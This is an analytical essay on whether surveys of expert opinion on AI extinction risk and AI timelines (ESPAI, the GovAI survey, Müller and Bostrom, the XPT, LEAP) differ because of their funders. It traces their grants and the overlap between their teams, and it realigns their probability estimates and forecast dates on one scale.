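# Do AI risk surveys by differently funded groups give different results?

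## The four surveys, who paid for them, and the charge of bias

Since the early 2010s, several research groups have asked AI researchers and forecasters when machines will be able to do most human work, and how likely such machines are to do humanity lasting harm. Nobody can check the answers yet, so how much readers believe them depends a lot on whether they trust the people asking. The best-known survey is probably the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the nonprofit AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at about 5%.

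That figure made headlines in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then reported that some AI researchers thought the survey was biased towards alarming results. Critics were suspicious partly because AI Impacts had taken money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and many of the movement's funders treat AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest grantmaker with links to the movement. Critics also objected to the wording of the questions and the choice of conferences, but those objections would apply whoever had funded the survey.

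Comparing AI Impacts' results with those of other surveys can test for funder bias only if the other surveys had different funders. Three surveys are usually suggested for this comparison: a poll by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Two of the three got a good part of their money from the same donors as AI Impacts.

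### What would count as a funding effect

A funding effect is a difference in a study's results caused by who paid for it. Funding could affect a survey's results through its questions, sample, analysis or reporting.

A team funded by people worried about extinction may ask about extinction and leave out discrimination or job losses. It may also look for respondents in places its donors frequent. For example, the XPT's organisers posted their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Posting there quickly reaches people who know about existential risk, but also people who already worry about it.

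Researchers' preferences could also influence the results through choices made in the analysis. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report of the GovAI survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) dropped 228 of 524 responses, nearly all because the respondent had skipped the forecasting questions. They also combined forecasts using a different method from the one in their pre-analysis plan. Both choices look harmless. They ran the planned method too, and the central forecast hardly moved.

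The surveys also differ in which results they put in the abstract. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the roughly one-in-three chance of a bad outcome in its abstract but omits the 52% that the same respondents gave to good ones, while the GovAI abstract stresses "significant optimism". Neither abstract is false, but a reader who saw only the abstracts would think the two groups of experts disagreed more than they did.

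A funding effect can arise without a donor asking for anything. Researchers may act on a guess about what the donor would like, or may be influenced without being aware of it.

### Who asked whom

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts*, and Grace has led all four rounds of ESPAI. The 2016 round had 352 respondents. In 2022 the team wrote to authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 responded. For 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it expanded the survey to six publication venues, wrote to around 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses.

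People cite the GovAI survey as both a 2019 survey and a 2022 one, but it is a single survey, separate from AI Impacts' own 2022 round. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They sent a corrected version to part of the sample in March 2020 after a technical error, and published the results in June 2022. They contacted 2,652 researchers and received 524 responses, of which 296 were used in the forecasting analysis.

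Müller and Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a one-page online questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 answered. They published a short version of the results in 2014 and the full chapter in 2016.

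The XPT was a tournament that ran from June through October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his book *Superforecasting*, led the team, which now works as FRI. The 169 participants (FRI, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*) were specialists in various threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how they made forecasts, argued over them for months and tried to change each other's minds, mostly without success.

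### Tracing the money

AI Impacts has one grant on record for the survey itself, which was $345,000 from Open Philanthropy some time after June 2022. Open Philanthropy revised the sum in March 2024, so the money probably went to the 2023 round, the 2024 round or both.

The rest was general support, which a group can spend as it likes. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts General Support 2016* (2016) lists $32,000 and mentions another grant of $620,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki, a site that copies grant records, lists a $100,000 renewal that passed through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022) lists another $364,893. With the survey grant, these total about $1.46 million from one donor.

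EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* lists other donors to the group as of July 2022. It had also received over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others, $250,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the crypto exchange FTX, and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts*, an entry that the site flags as needing attention, lists about $341,000 more in 2023 from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. All of these donors have backed work on the dangers of advanced AI, so the critics are right about where the money came from.

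The dates complicate the charge, though, because the Open Philanthropy grants on record cannot explain why ESPAI asks about extremely bad outcomes. Researchers answered the first ESPAI in May and June 2016, and the $32,000 from Open Philanthropy came that December. The 2016 form already asked for the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example, and Müller and Bostrom had used nearly the same five-step scale in 2012. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, apart from a few additions. Some other donor with similar worries might have influenced the choice of question, because AI Impacts had existed since 2014 and someone was funding it.

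The GovAI survey has the most mixed backing. Zhang and colleagues name six funders:

- Open Philanthropy, through a grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI
- the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of Effective Altruism Funds
- the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department programme for social science
- a scholars programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation
- an OECD fellowship on the future of work
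- the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

Only the first two funders have clear ties to EA. The paper gives no amounts, so the EA-linked share could be anywhere from a small part to most of the budget. The paper also acknowledges "research support" from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which may or may not mean money. One author, Allan Dafoe, had by then taken a job at the AI company DeepMind, which is a different kind of interest.

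The sums are clearer for the XPT. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of $572,000 for the tournament, of which the fund paid $200,000 and an unnamed donor paid $372,000. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* (2021) records a further $275,000 for Tetlock's team to plan "a possible large-scale forecasting tournament". This money may have covered more than the XPT. Members of Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs promise to donate, paid for a design paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022).

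Much larger sums came after the participants had finished. Good Ventures is the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* (2022) lists a total of $6,305,675 in December 2022. Open Philanthropy described the purpose as advancing forecasting "as a tool to improve public policy and reduce existential risk". Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* (2023) lists $150,000 for a project on why forecasters disagree about AI risk, and Good Ventures also lists a $75,000 prize for the write-up of the XPT. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a later $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, and Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) lists $10,080,000 in February 2025. These sums total about $17.7 million, some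 thirty times the budget in the Long-Term Future Fund's report.

Open Philanthropy's December 2022 grants came too late to change the answers people gave in June, but they could still have mattered in two ways. FRI published its results in 2023, so the team wrote them up as an Open Philanthropy grantee. A team that hopes for a large grant also has a reason to please the donor beforehand. But the write-up gave prominence to superforecasters who thought the risk from AI much lower than the specialists did, which is hard to explain if Open Philanthropy was paying for alarming results.

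Müller and Bostrom name no funder. They list their affiliations as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research school at the university. They also told respondents that the results would appear on the site of Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. These bodies are the most likely source of salaries and web hosting, but the affiliations don't prove who paid, and the donors behind these bodies in 2012 and 2013 remain unidentified. The poll consisted of seven short questions and some emails, so it may not have needed its own grant. Open Philanthropy's grants to Oxford came too late to have funded it, since the earliest Open Philanthropy grant to any of these teams dates from March 2016, almost three years after the poll closed.

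| Survey | For the survey itself | General or earlier support for the team | After the answers were in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI (AI Impacts) | Open Philanthropy, $345,000 | Open Philanthropy, about $1.1 million in four grants; Survival and Flourishing Fund, over $450,000; Future Fund, $250,000; Effective Altruism Funds, $75,000; Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, about $341,000 | No clean line, since money that follows one round precedes the next |
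| GovAI survey | Six named funders, two of them EA-linked; no amounts | Not separable from the survey money | Long-Term Future Fund, $177,000 (2021) |
| XPT (FRI) | Long-Term Future Fund, $200,000; unnamed donor, $372,000; Open Philanthropy, $275,000 for planning; Founders Pledge members, design paper, no amount | Open Philanthropy to Tetlock, $500,000 (2016) and $1.55 million | Open Philanthropy, about $17.7 million in all |
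| Müller and Bostrom | No funder named | Oxford affiliations only; donors unidentified | None traced |

The $177,000 in the GovAI row helped set up the centre as an independent nonprofit when it left Oxford. The Long-Term Future Fund awarded this money in the same round as its funding for the XPT, and together they made up 38% of that round's total.

Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (or its parent, Effective Altruism Funds) thus helped fund three of the four surveys. The two donors are also connected. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund and wrote up its XPT grant, worked at Open Philanthropy, though Bergal presented the views in the grant report as personal. The fund had just received $675,000 from Tallinn, whose money also reached AI Impacts. Comparing ESPAI, the GovAI survey and the XPT therefore comes close to holding the funder constant. Funding is a poor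 explanation for any disagreement among the three, and agreement would do little to rule out funder bias.

### The same people

The teams also overlap. Zhang and Dafoe co-wrote the paper on AI Impacts' 2016 survey with Grace and two others. Three years later they recontacted all 352 of its respondents for the GovAI survey and reused many of its questions. Grace gave feedback on the GovAI paper, and one of its footnotes reads "In the 2016 survey, we asked respondents", as if the two surveys were one project. The GovAI survey is useful for other purposes, but it would be odd to call it an outside check on AI Impacts.

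The links to the XPT are weaker. Michael Horowitz, another GovAI author, worked at the University of Pennsylvania, as Tetlock did, and the two had published together on forecasting. Bostrom's former institute published the tournament's design paper as a technical report. One XPT question is whether Bostrom, who co-authored another of the surveys, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, so his own statement will decide the answer.

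Some of the people Müller and Bostrom thanked also come up in connection with funding. Daniel Dewey commented on drafts of their paper and later handled Open Philanthropy's $100,000 renewal for AI Impacts. Toby Ord helped word their questionnaire. Bergal argued that the Long-Term Future Fund should pay for the XPT because the world needed forecasts that outsiders would find more credible than the best available, which Bergal took to be Ord's.

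Commenting on a draft is a weak form of influence, and small fields are always like this. Still, the four surveys come from one circle of acquaintances, so they would not be four independent measurements even if each had a different funder.

### Katja Grace's reply

Grace has answered the charge twice. Grace first conceded to Scientific American that if the criticism was "that we are EAs, it's probably hard to head off", but pointed to having written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and added that opinion inside AI Impacts varies more than outsiders think. Later, in the FAQ, Grace argued that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to do anything special to please a donor, let alone something dishonest. A lot of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, whom AI Impacts pays to reduce non-response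 bias, the error that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who do not. Grace argues that nobody would spend $100,000 to remove a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

The part about payments holds up fairly well. Paying about 2,000 people $50 each comes to the $100,000 Grace mentions, or 29% of Open Philanthropy's survey grant if that grant covered a single round. A team set on an alarming answer could have avoided this substantial expense by writing only to people it knew. But the payments are relevant only to the sample, and most of the critics in Scientific American objected to the questions.

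If money was as easy to find as the remark suggests, there was less motive to flatter any one donor, since another would step in. But as far as the records go, the donors who made it easy to find all had a prior interest in AI risk. A team that wanted to survey the same researchers about, say, labour rights might have had more trouble finding money.

The reply does not address selection. Donors can fund groups that already share their interests, and the researchers then ask, in good faith, what they would have asked anyway. Open Philanthropy has been open about choosing people it knows. Good Ventures' *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* (2016) lists the fact that several staff members already followed Tetlock's research as one reason for a $500,000 grant. The survey grant to AI Impacts was filed under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so the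 donor had settled on the subject before it picked the grantee.

A funder may choose researchers who don't already share its views. Bergal and colleagues describe the three people behind the XPT as strong on forecasting and "less well-versed in existential risk", and the fund wanted them for their reputation with outsiders. Bergal then asked Max Daniel to check in with them regularly and introduce them to people in the existential risk community, so the fund helped choose whom they met.

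Whether selection counts as a funding effect depends on what would have happened without the donors. If Grace would have run the same survey on a government grant, the donors did not change the 5% figure. But they did help decide that there would be several large surveys about AI and extinction, and that affects what the public hears from AI researchers even when each survey is honest.

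## Putting the risk and timeline estimates on one scale

Much of the spread in these surveys' estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster exists only because the teams asked about different events and summarised the answers in different ways. People who compare the surveys tend to take one number from each, which gives 18% for Müller and Bostrom's poll, 5% for AI Impacts and 2% for the GovAI survey. The XPT has separate figures for AI experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%). The highest of these estimates is nearly fifty times the lowest.

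### What each team asked

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that can do human work as well as people can, would exist at some point. They then asked how it would affect humanity in the long run, without setting a deadline. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Philosophers in this field use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

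AI Impacts and GovAI kept the five outcomes, the open-ended timeframe and the assumption that HLMI will exist, but relabelled the worst outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' 5% is therefore a probability given HLMI, and a respondent who thinks HLMI is centuries away, or will never come, could still answer 5%. Respondents could also have had something other than extinction in mind, since extinction was only an example.

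AI Impacts later added questions that drop the assumption and ask directly about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the results:

- For AI advances causing this outcome at any time, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- For AI advances causing it within the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.
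- For humans' inability to control AI causing it, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall.

The XPT question was the strictest. Forecasters gave the probability that AI would wipe out humanity, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2100. They did not have to assume HLMI, so anyone who doubted that AI would get that far had a reason to give a lower probability. The XPT's definition also excluded disempowerment, such as billions of people living under the permanent control of machines, which many of AI Impacts' respondents would presumably call extremely bad.

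### Means and medians

Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, while the other headline figures are medians. The two can differ widely on questions like these, because most people give low answers and a few give very high ones.

Suppose nine researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 40 and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 14%, which is the total of 126 divided by nine. The two highest answers account for 100 of those 126 points. If the most worried researcher lowers their answer from 60% to 15%, the mean falls to 9% and the median stays at 5%.

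AI Impacts' real results changed in this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median of 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Comparing means with means shrinks the gap between Müller and Bostrom's survey and the others. Their mean is 18%, against 14% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 9% in its 2023 survey, and 7% in GovAI's survey (a figure Zhang and colleagues give in a footnote). The 18% is about 1.3 times AI Impacts' 2022 mean and twice its 2023 mean, but more than three times its median of 5%.

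Another advantage of means is that they can be added. Each respondent's five answers sum to 100%, so the five means do too, whereas AI Impacts' 2023 medians sum to only 75%. The means for the two good outcomes total 52% in both Müller and Bostrom's survey and AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and about 59% in GovAI's. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were therefore as hopeful about a good outcome as AI Impacts' were, but they put more of the remaining probability on the worst outcome.

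### The 2016 and 2019 surveys

The best-matched pair is AI Impacts' 2016 survey and GovAI's 2019 survey. Both teams wrote to authors from the same two machine learning conferences, and about a fifth replied each time. Both teams asked the impact question in almost the same words, and Open Philanthropy was among the funders of both.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in 2016. In 2019 it was 2%. That looks like a large drop, but the other four medians hardly moved:

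| Outcome | 2016 median | 2019 median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the answers as a whole had changed. They scored the outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad and weighted each score by the probability respondents gave it. The result was 0.52 for 2016 and 0.59 for 2019, both about halfway between neutral and "on balance good". The difference was not significant at the usual 5% threshold. The p-value was 0.08, which means that a difference at least this big would turn up about 8% of the time if opinion had not changed.

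The test covers the whole scale, so its result doesn't prove that the worst-case answers stayed the same. But a drop from 5% to 2% may reflect only a small shift in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, so a median can jump from one to the next when only a few respondents change their minds.

The two teams defined HLMI differently for most respondents. Zhang and colleagues gave the old definition to the people they recontacted from 2016 and a new one to everyone else. They pooled the two groups' scores because the scores did not differ significantly, so the change in definition probably doesn't obscure a real difference between the two teams' results.

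The other surveys that published means can be scored the same way. AI Impacts' 2023 round scores 0.39 and Müller and Bostrom's poll scores 0.27. All four scores fall between neutral and "on balance good", with Müller and Bostrom's respondents the least optimistic and GovAI's the most.

GovAI also has the lowest mean for an extremely bad outcome, at 7%. AI Impacts found a mean of 14% three years later, but when the same team asked the same question a little over a year after that, the mean had fallen to 9%. The seven-point gap between the two teams is not much larger than this five-point drop within one team's surveys.

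### Adding the assumption of HLMI to the XPT

The XPT's figures are low partly because they account for the chance that powerful AI never arrives. The probability of extinction from AI is roughly the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. AI Impacts, GovAI, and Müller and Bostrom asked only for the chance of extinction if it arrives.

FRI also asked for it in a follow-up survey after the tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI risk forecasts with FRI, reports that 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that changed the world as profoundly. This definition is close to that of HLMI.

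| Group | By 2100, nothing assumed | By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | By 2200, if AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The first column differs from the headline figures of 0.38% and 3% because it covers only people who also took the follow-up survey. The last column is probably closest to the "long run" in the other surveys.

With the assumption added, the XPT's AI experts no longer look less worried than AI Impacts' respondents. Their 6% or 7% is slightly above AI Impacts' 5%, even though they were asked only about extinction. The results are also similar when the assumption is dropped from both sides. The XPT estimate is then 3% by 2100, compared with 5% within 100 years in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which covered a longer period and included disempowerment. The XPT figure is also uncertain because it comes from 29 people. Its 95%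 confidence interval, as quoted by Grace and colleagues in their 2025 journal article, runs from 0.49% to 10%, which includes both GovAI's 2% and AI Impacts' 5%.

The superforecasters' estimates remain well below everyone else's in the short run. They gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and the AI experts gave it 20%, so the two groups were fairly close on whether it would come. But the experts thought extinction by 2100 was six times as likely as the superforecasters did if AGI came by 2070. Most of their disagreement was therefore about how dangerous AGI would be. For extinction by 2200, the ratio narrows to a little over two to one, and the superforecasters' 3% is above GovAI's median of 2%.

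### When HLMI arrives

The teams also asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and here the definitions matter more.

Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040. The mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few picked very late ones. Both averages exclude the seven of 170 respondents who answered "never".

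In 2016, AI Impacts used a stricter definition of HLMI, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team changed the definition partly because it feared that earlier respondents had taken HLMI to mean something fairly modest. The new forecast was 45 years, or about 2061.

Some of the difference from 2040 comes from how the answers were combined. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years respondents gave. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. A plain median of the AI Impacts respondents who got the question in Müller and Bostrom's format gives 2057. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data with a third method, taking the median of the curves' parameters, and got 2058. The choice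 of method therefore accounts for three or four years of the difference, leaving a gap of about 17 years.

The easier definition might explain those 17 years. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that surveys with less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. The GovAI survey casts doubt on this explanation because its forecast was 2060, although its definition only required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than everyone at everything. Among the 49 people whose answers Zhang and colleagues could match across both surveys, the forecast under the old definition had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

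AI Impacts' 2022 survey again gave 2060. The team first published this figure as 2059, and the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) attributes the extra year to small changes in code and data cleaning. The 2023 survey gave 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on a partly different set of conferences, but respondents from the original two held very similar views to the rest. This 13-year shift within one series of surveys is almost as large as the gap between AI Impacts and Müller and Bostrom.

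The XPT had no HLMI question. For the closest question, participants forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts, of whom only nine answered.

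These dates are similar to AI Impacts', but the tests involve no physical work and have no cost requirement, so they are easier to meet than HLMI. The follow-up survey's definition of AGI is closer to HLMI. Both groups gave AGI a 20% chance or less by 2070, so their 50% date must be after 2070, later than in any of the HLMI surveys. Forecasters weren't very consistent about this. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which is nearly the same claim.

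### The figures for 2026

Grace and colleagues' October 2025 journal article covered only AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. It is unclear whether the 2024 results have come out since.

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly since 2025. In spring 2026, the institute asked whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. If this happens, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

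Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come by 2100. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Experts gave 2050 for a conditional chance of 50% and 2065 for 75%, so their overall chance reaches 50% between those years. AI Impacts' 2047 has the opposite problem, since its curves assume that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually. Whatever the exact year, LEAP's superforecasters now give a slightly earlier date than the experts, whereas in the XPT their date was 14 years later.

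In LEAP's next survey, experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median probability by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The earlier XPT used the same death toll, and its AI experts gave 12% without assuming any particular pace of progress. LEAP's experts thus gave a slightly lower probability even in the rapid scenario.

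LEAP's 10% is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far short of extinction, so it shouldn't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5%. In the XPT, AI experts thought such a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction. If LEAP's experts saw the same ratio, their figures for extinction would be about 0.5% and 2.5%, though that is only a guess.

### The aligned estimates

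The last column gives the year with a 50% chance of HLMI or the nearest equivalent. A dash means the sources named above give no such figure.

| Survey | Outcome | Assumption | Deadline | Median | Mean | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Extremely bad | HLMI | None | – | 18% | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Extremely bad | HLMI | None | 5% | – | 2061 |
| GovAI, 2019 | Extremely bad | HLMI | None | 2% | 7% | 2060 |
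| AI Impacts, 2022 | Extremely bad | HLMI | None | 5% | 14% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extremely bad | HLMI | None | 5% | 9% | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 2047 |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | None | 2100 | 3% | – | 2046 (four tests) |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | None | 2100 | 0.38% | – | 2060 (four tests) |
| XPT follow-up, AI experts | Extinction | AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 6% | – | After 2070 |
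| XPT follow-up, superforecasters | Extinction | AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | – | After 2070 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | Slow / rapid progress | 2100 | 2% / 10% | – | 2050, if AGI by 2100 |

On a common scale, the clearest remaining gap is between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT. Funding can't explain it, because both groups took part in the same tournament with the same backers. Müller and Bostrom's poll still has the highest mean risk and the earliest date, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures. GovAI's mean and median risk estimates are lower than AI Impacts', but the differences could be due almost entirely to the surveys being run in different years. AI Impacts' risk estimates no longer differ clearly from those of the XPT's AI experts.

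## What besides funding could explain the gaps

### Whom the teams asked

The highest mean in the comparison, Müller and Bostrom's 18% for an existential catastrophe, comes from pooling four groups with very different views. Müller and Bostrom also give the results for each group:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for "extremely bad" | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
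| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% | 2040 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% | 2048 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% | 2050 |
| Greek Association for AI | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% | 2050 |

The mean weighted by group size is (72 × 24 + 43 × 18 + 29 × 8 + 26 × 6) ÷ 170, or 17%. Rounding and skipped questions could account for the missing percentage point. The mean for the last two groups, which Müller and Bostrom call the technical ones, is 388 ÷ 55, or about 7%. That matches GovAI's mean and is slightly below AI Impacts' 9% for 2023, though 55 people is a small sample.

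People from the AGI conferences received a fifth of the invitations but sent 42% of the replies. Weighting each group by its invitations would make the overall mean 12%, between AI Impacts' means for 2022 and 2023. The mix of groups also affects the dates. The AGI group's median was 2040, while the other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. Without the AGI group, the 21-year gap between this poll's date and the date in AI Impacts' 2016 survey would shrink to 11–13 years.

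These groups differed on more than risk. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors picked whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software.

All four groups answered the same questionnaire from the philosophers Müller and Bostrom, so a donor's influence on the questions can't explain why one group's risk estimate was four times another's. A donor could still have influenced which groups were surveyed, but a simpler explanation is that Müller and Bostrom wrote to people they could easily reach, since they had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended.

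Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar complaint about AI Impacts' survey, telling Scientific American that it left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. AI Impacts found that adding four venues in 2023 hardly changed the answers, but those were general AI venues, so the result is weak evidence of how ethics researchers would have answered.

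The XPT gives the clearest case of a gap that funding can't explain. Its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about eight times the superforecasters' figure, though both groups took part in the same project with the same backers. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the write-up of the tournament, considered whether experts are simply more alarmed about everything. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, which counts against that explanation.

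AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about how AI would affect the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that yearly world economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this disagreement helps explain the gap on extinction, because people who expect AI to transform the economy suddenly have more reason to expect it to get out of control.

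Self-selection may have narrowed the gap. Three superforecasters told Karger they declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. If so, the tournament missed people at both extremes.

Hadshar describes a later FRI project that found an even wider gap among 22 people chosen because they already disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Because of that selection, the gap isn't typical of experts and forecasters in general, but it shows how easily the mix of participants could determine a survey's average.

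### How the teams put the question

FRI also ran the most dramatic test of wording, described in its 2023 report on the XPT. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give their estimates as "1-in-X".

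The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than before.

The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the information that came with it, so it can't show which change mattered. Respondents may also have anchored on the examples, since both medians are within a factor of three of one of them, the newborn's chance of becoming president.

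In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, as far as Grace knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Grace also argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would answer 0% or 1% rather than 5%. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would be hard to say what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant.

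The argument about whole numbers is fairly convincing for AI researchers, who work with probabilities more than most people do. The point about a single observation would be stronger if other teams had tried and failed to reproduce the result, but Grace mentions no such attempt. Grace adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, but that may only be because people who find the risk high spend more time thinking about it.

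The experiment explains less of the gaps between surveys than its size suggests, because all four teams asked for percentages. If percentages inflate small risks, they probably inflate all four sets of results. They might inflate the superforecasters' answers least, since superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, and that could account for some of the gap between the XPT's two groups. "1-in-X" medians for both groups would settle this, but FRI hasn't published them for either.

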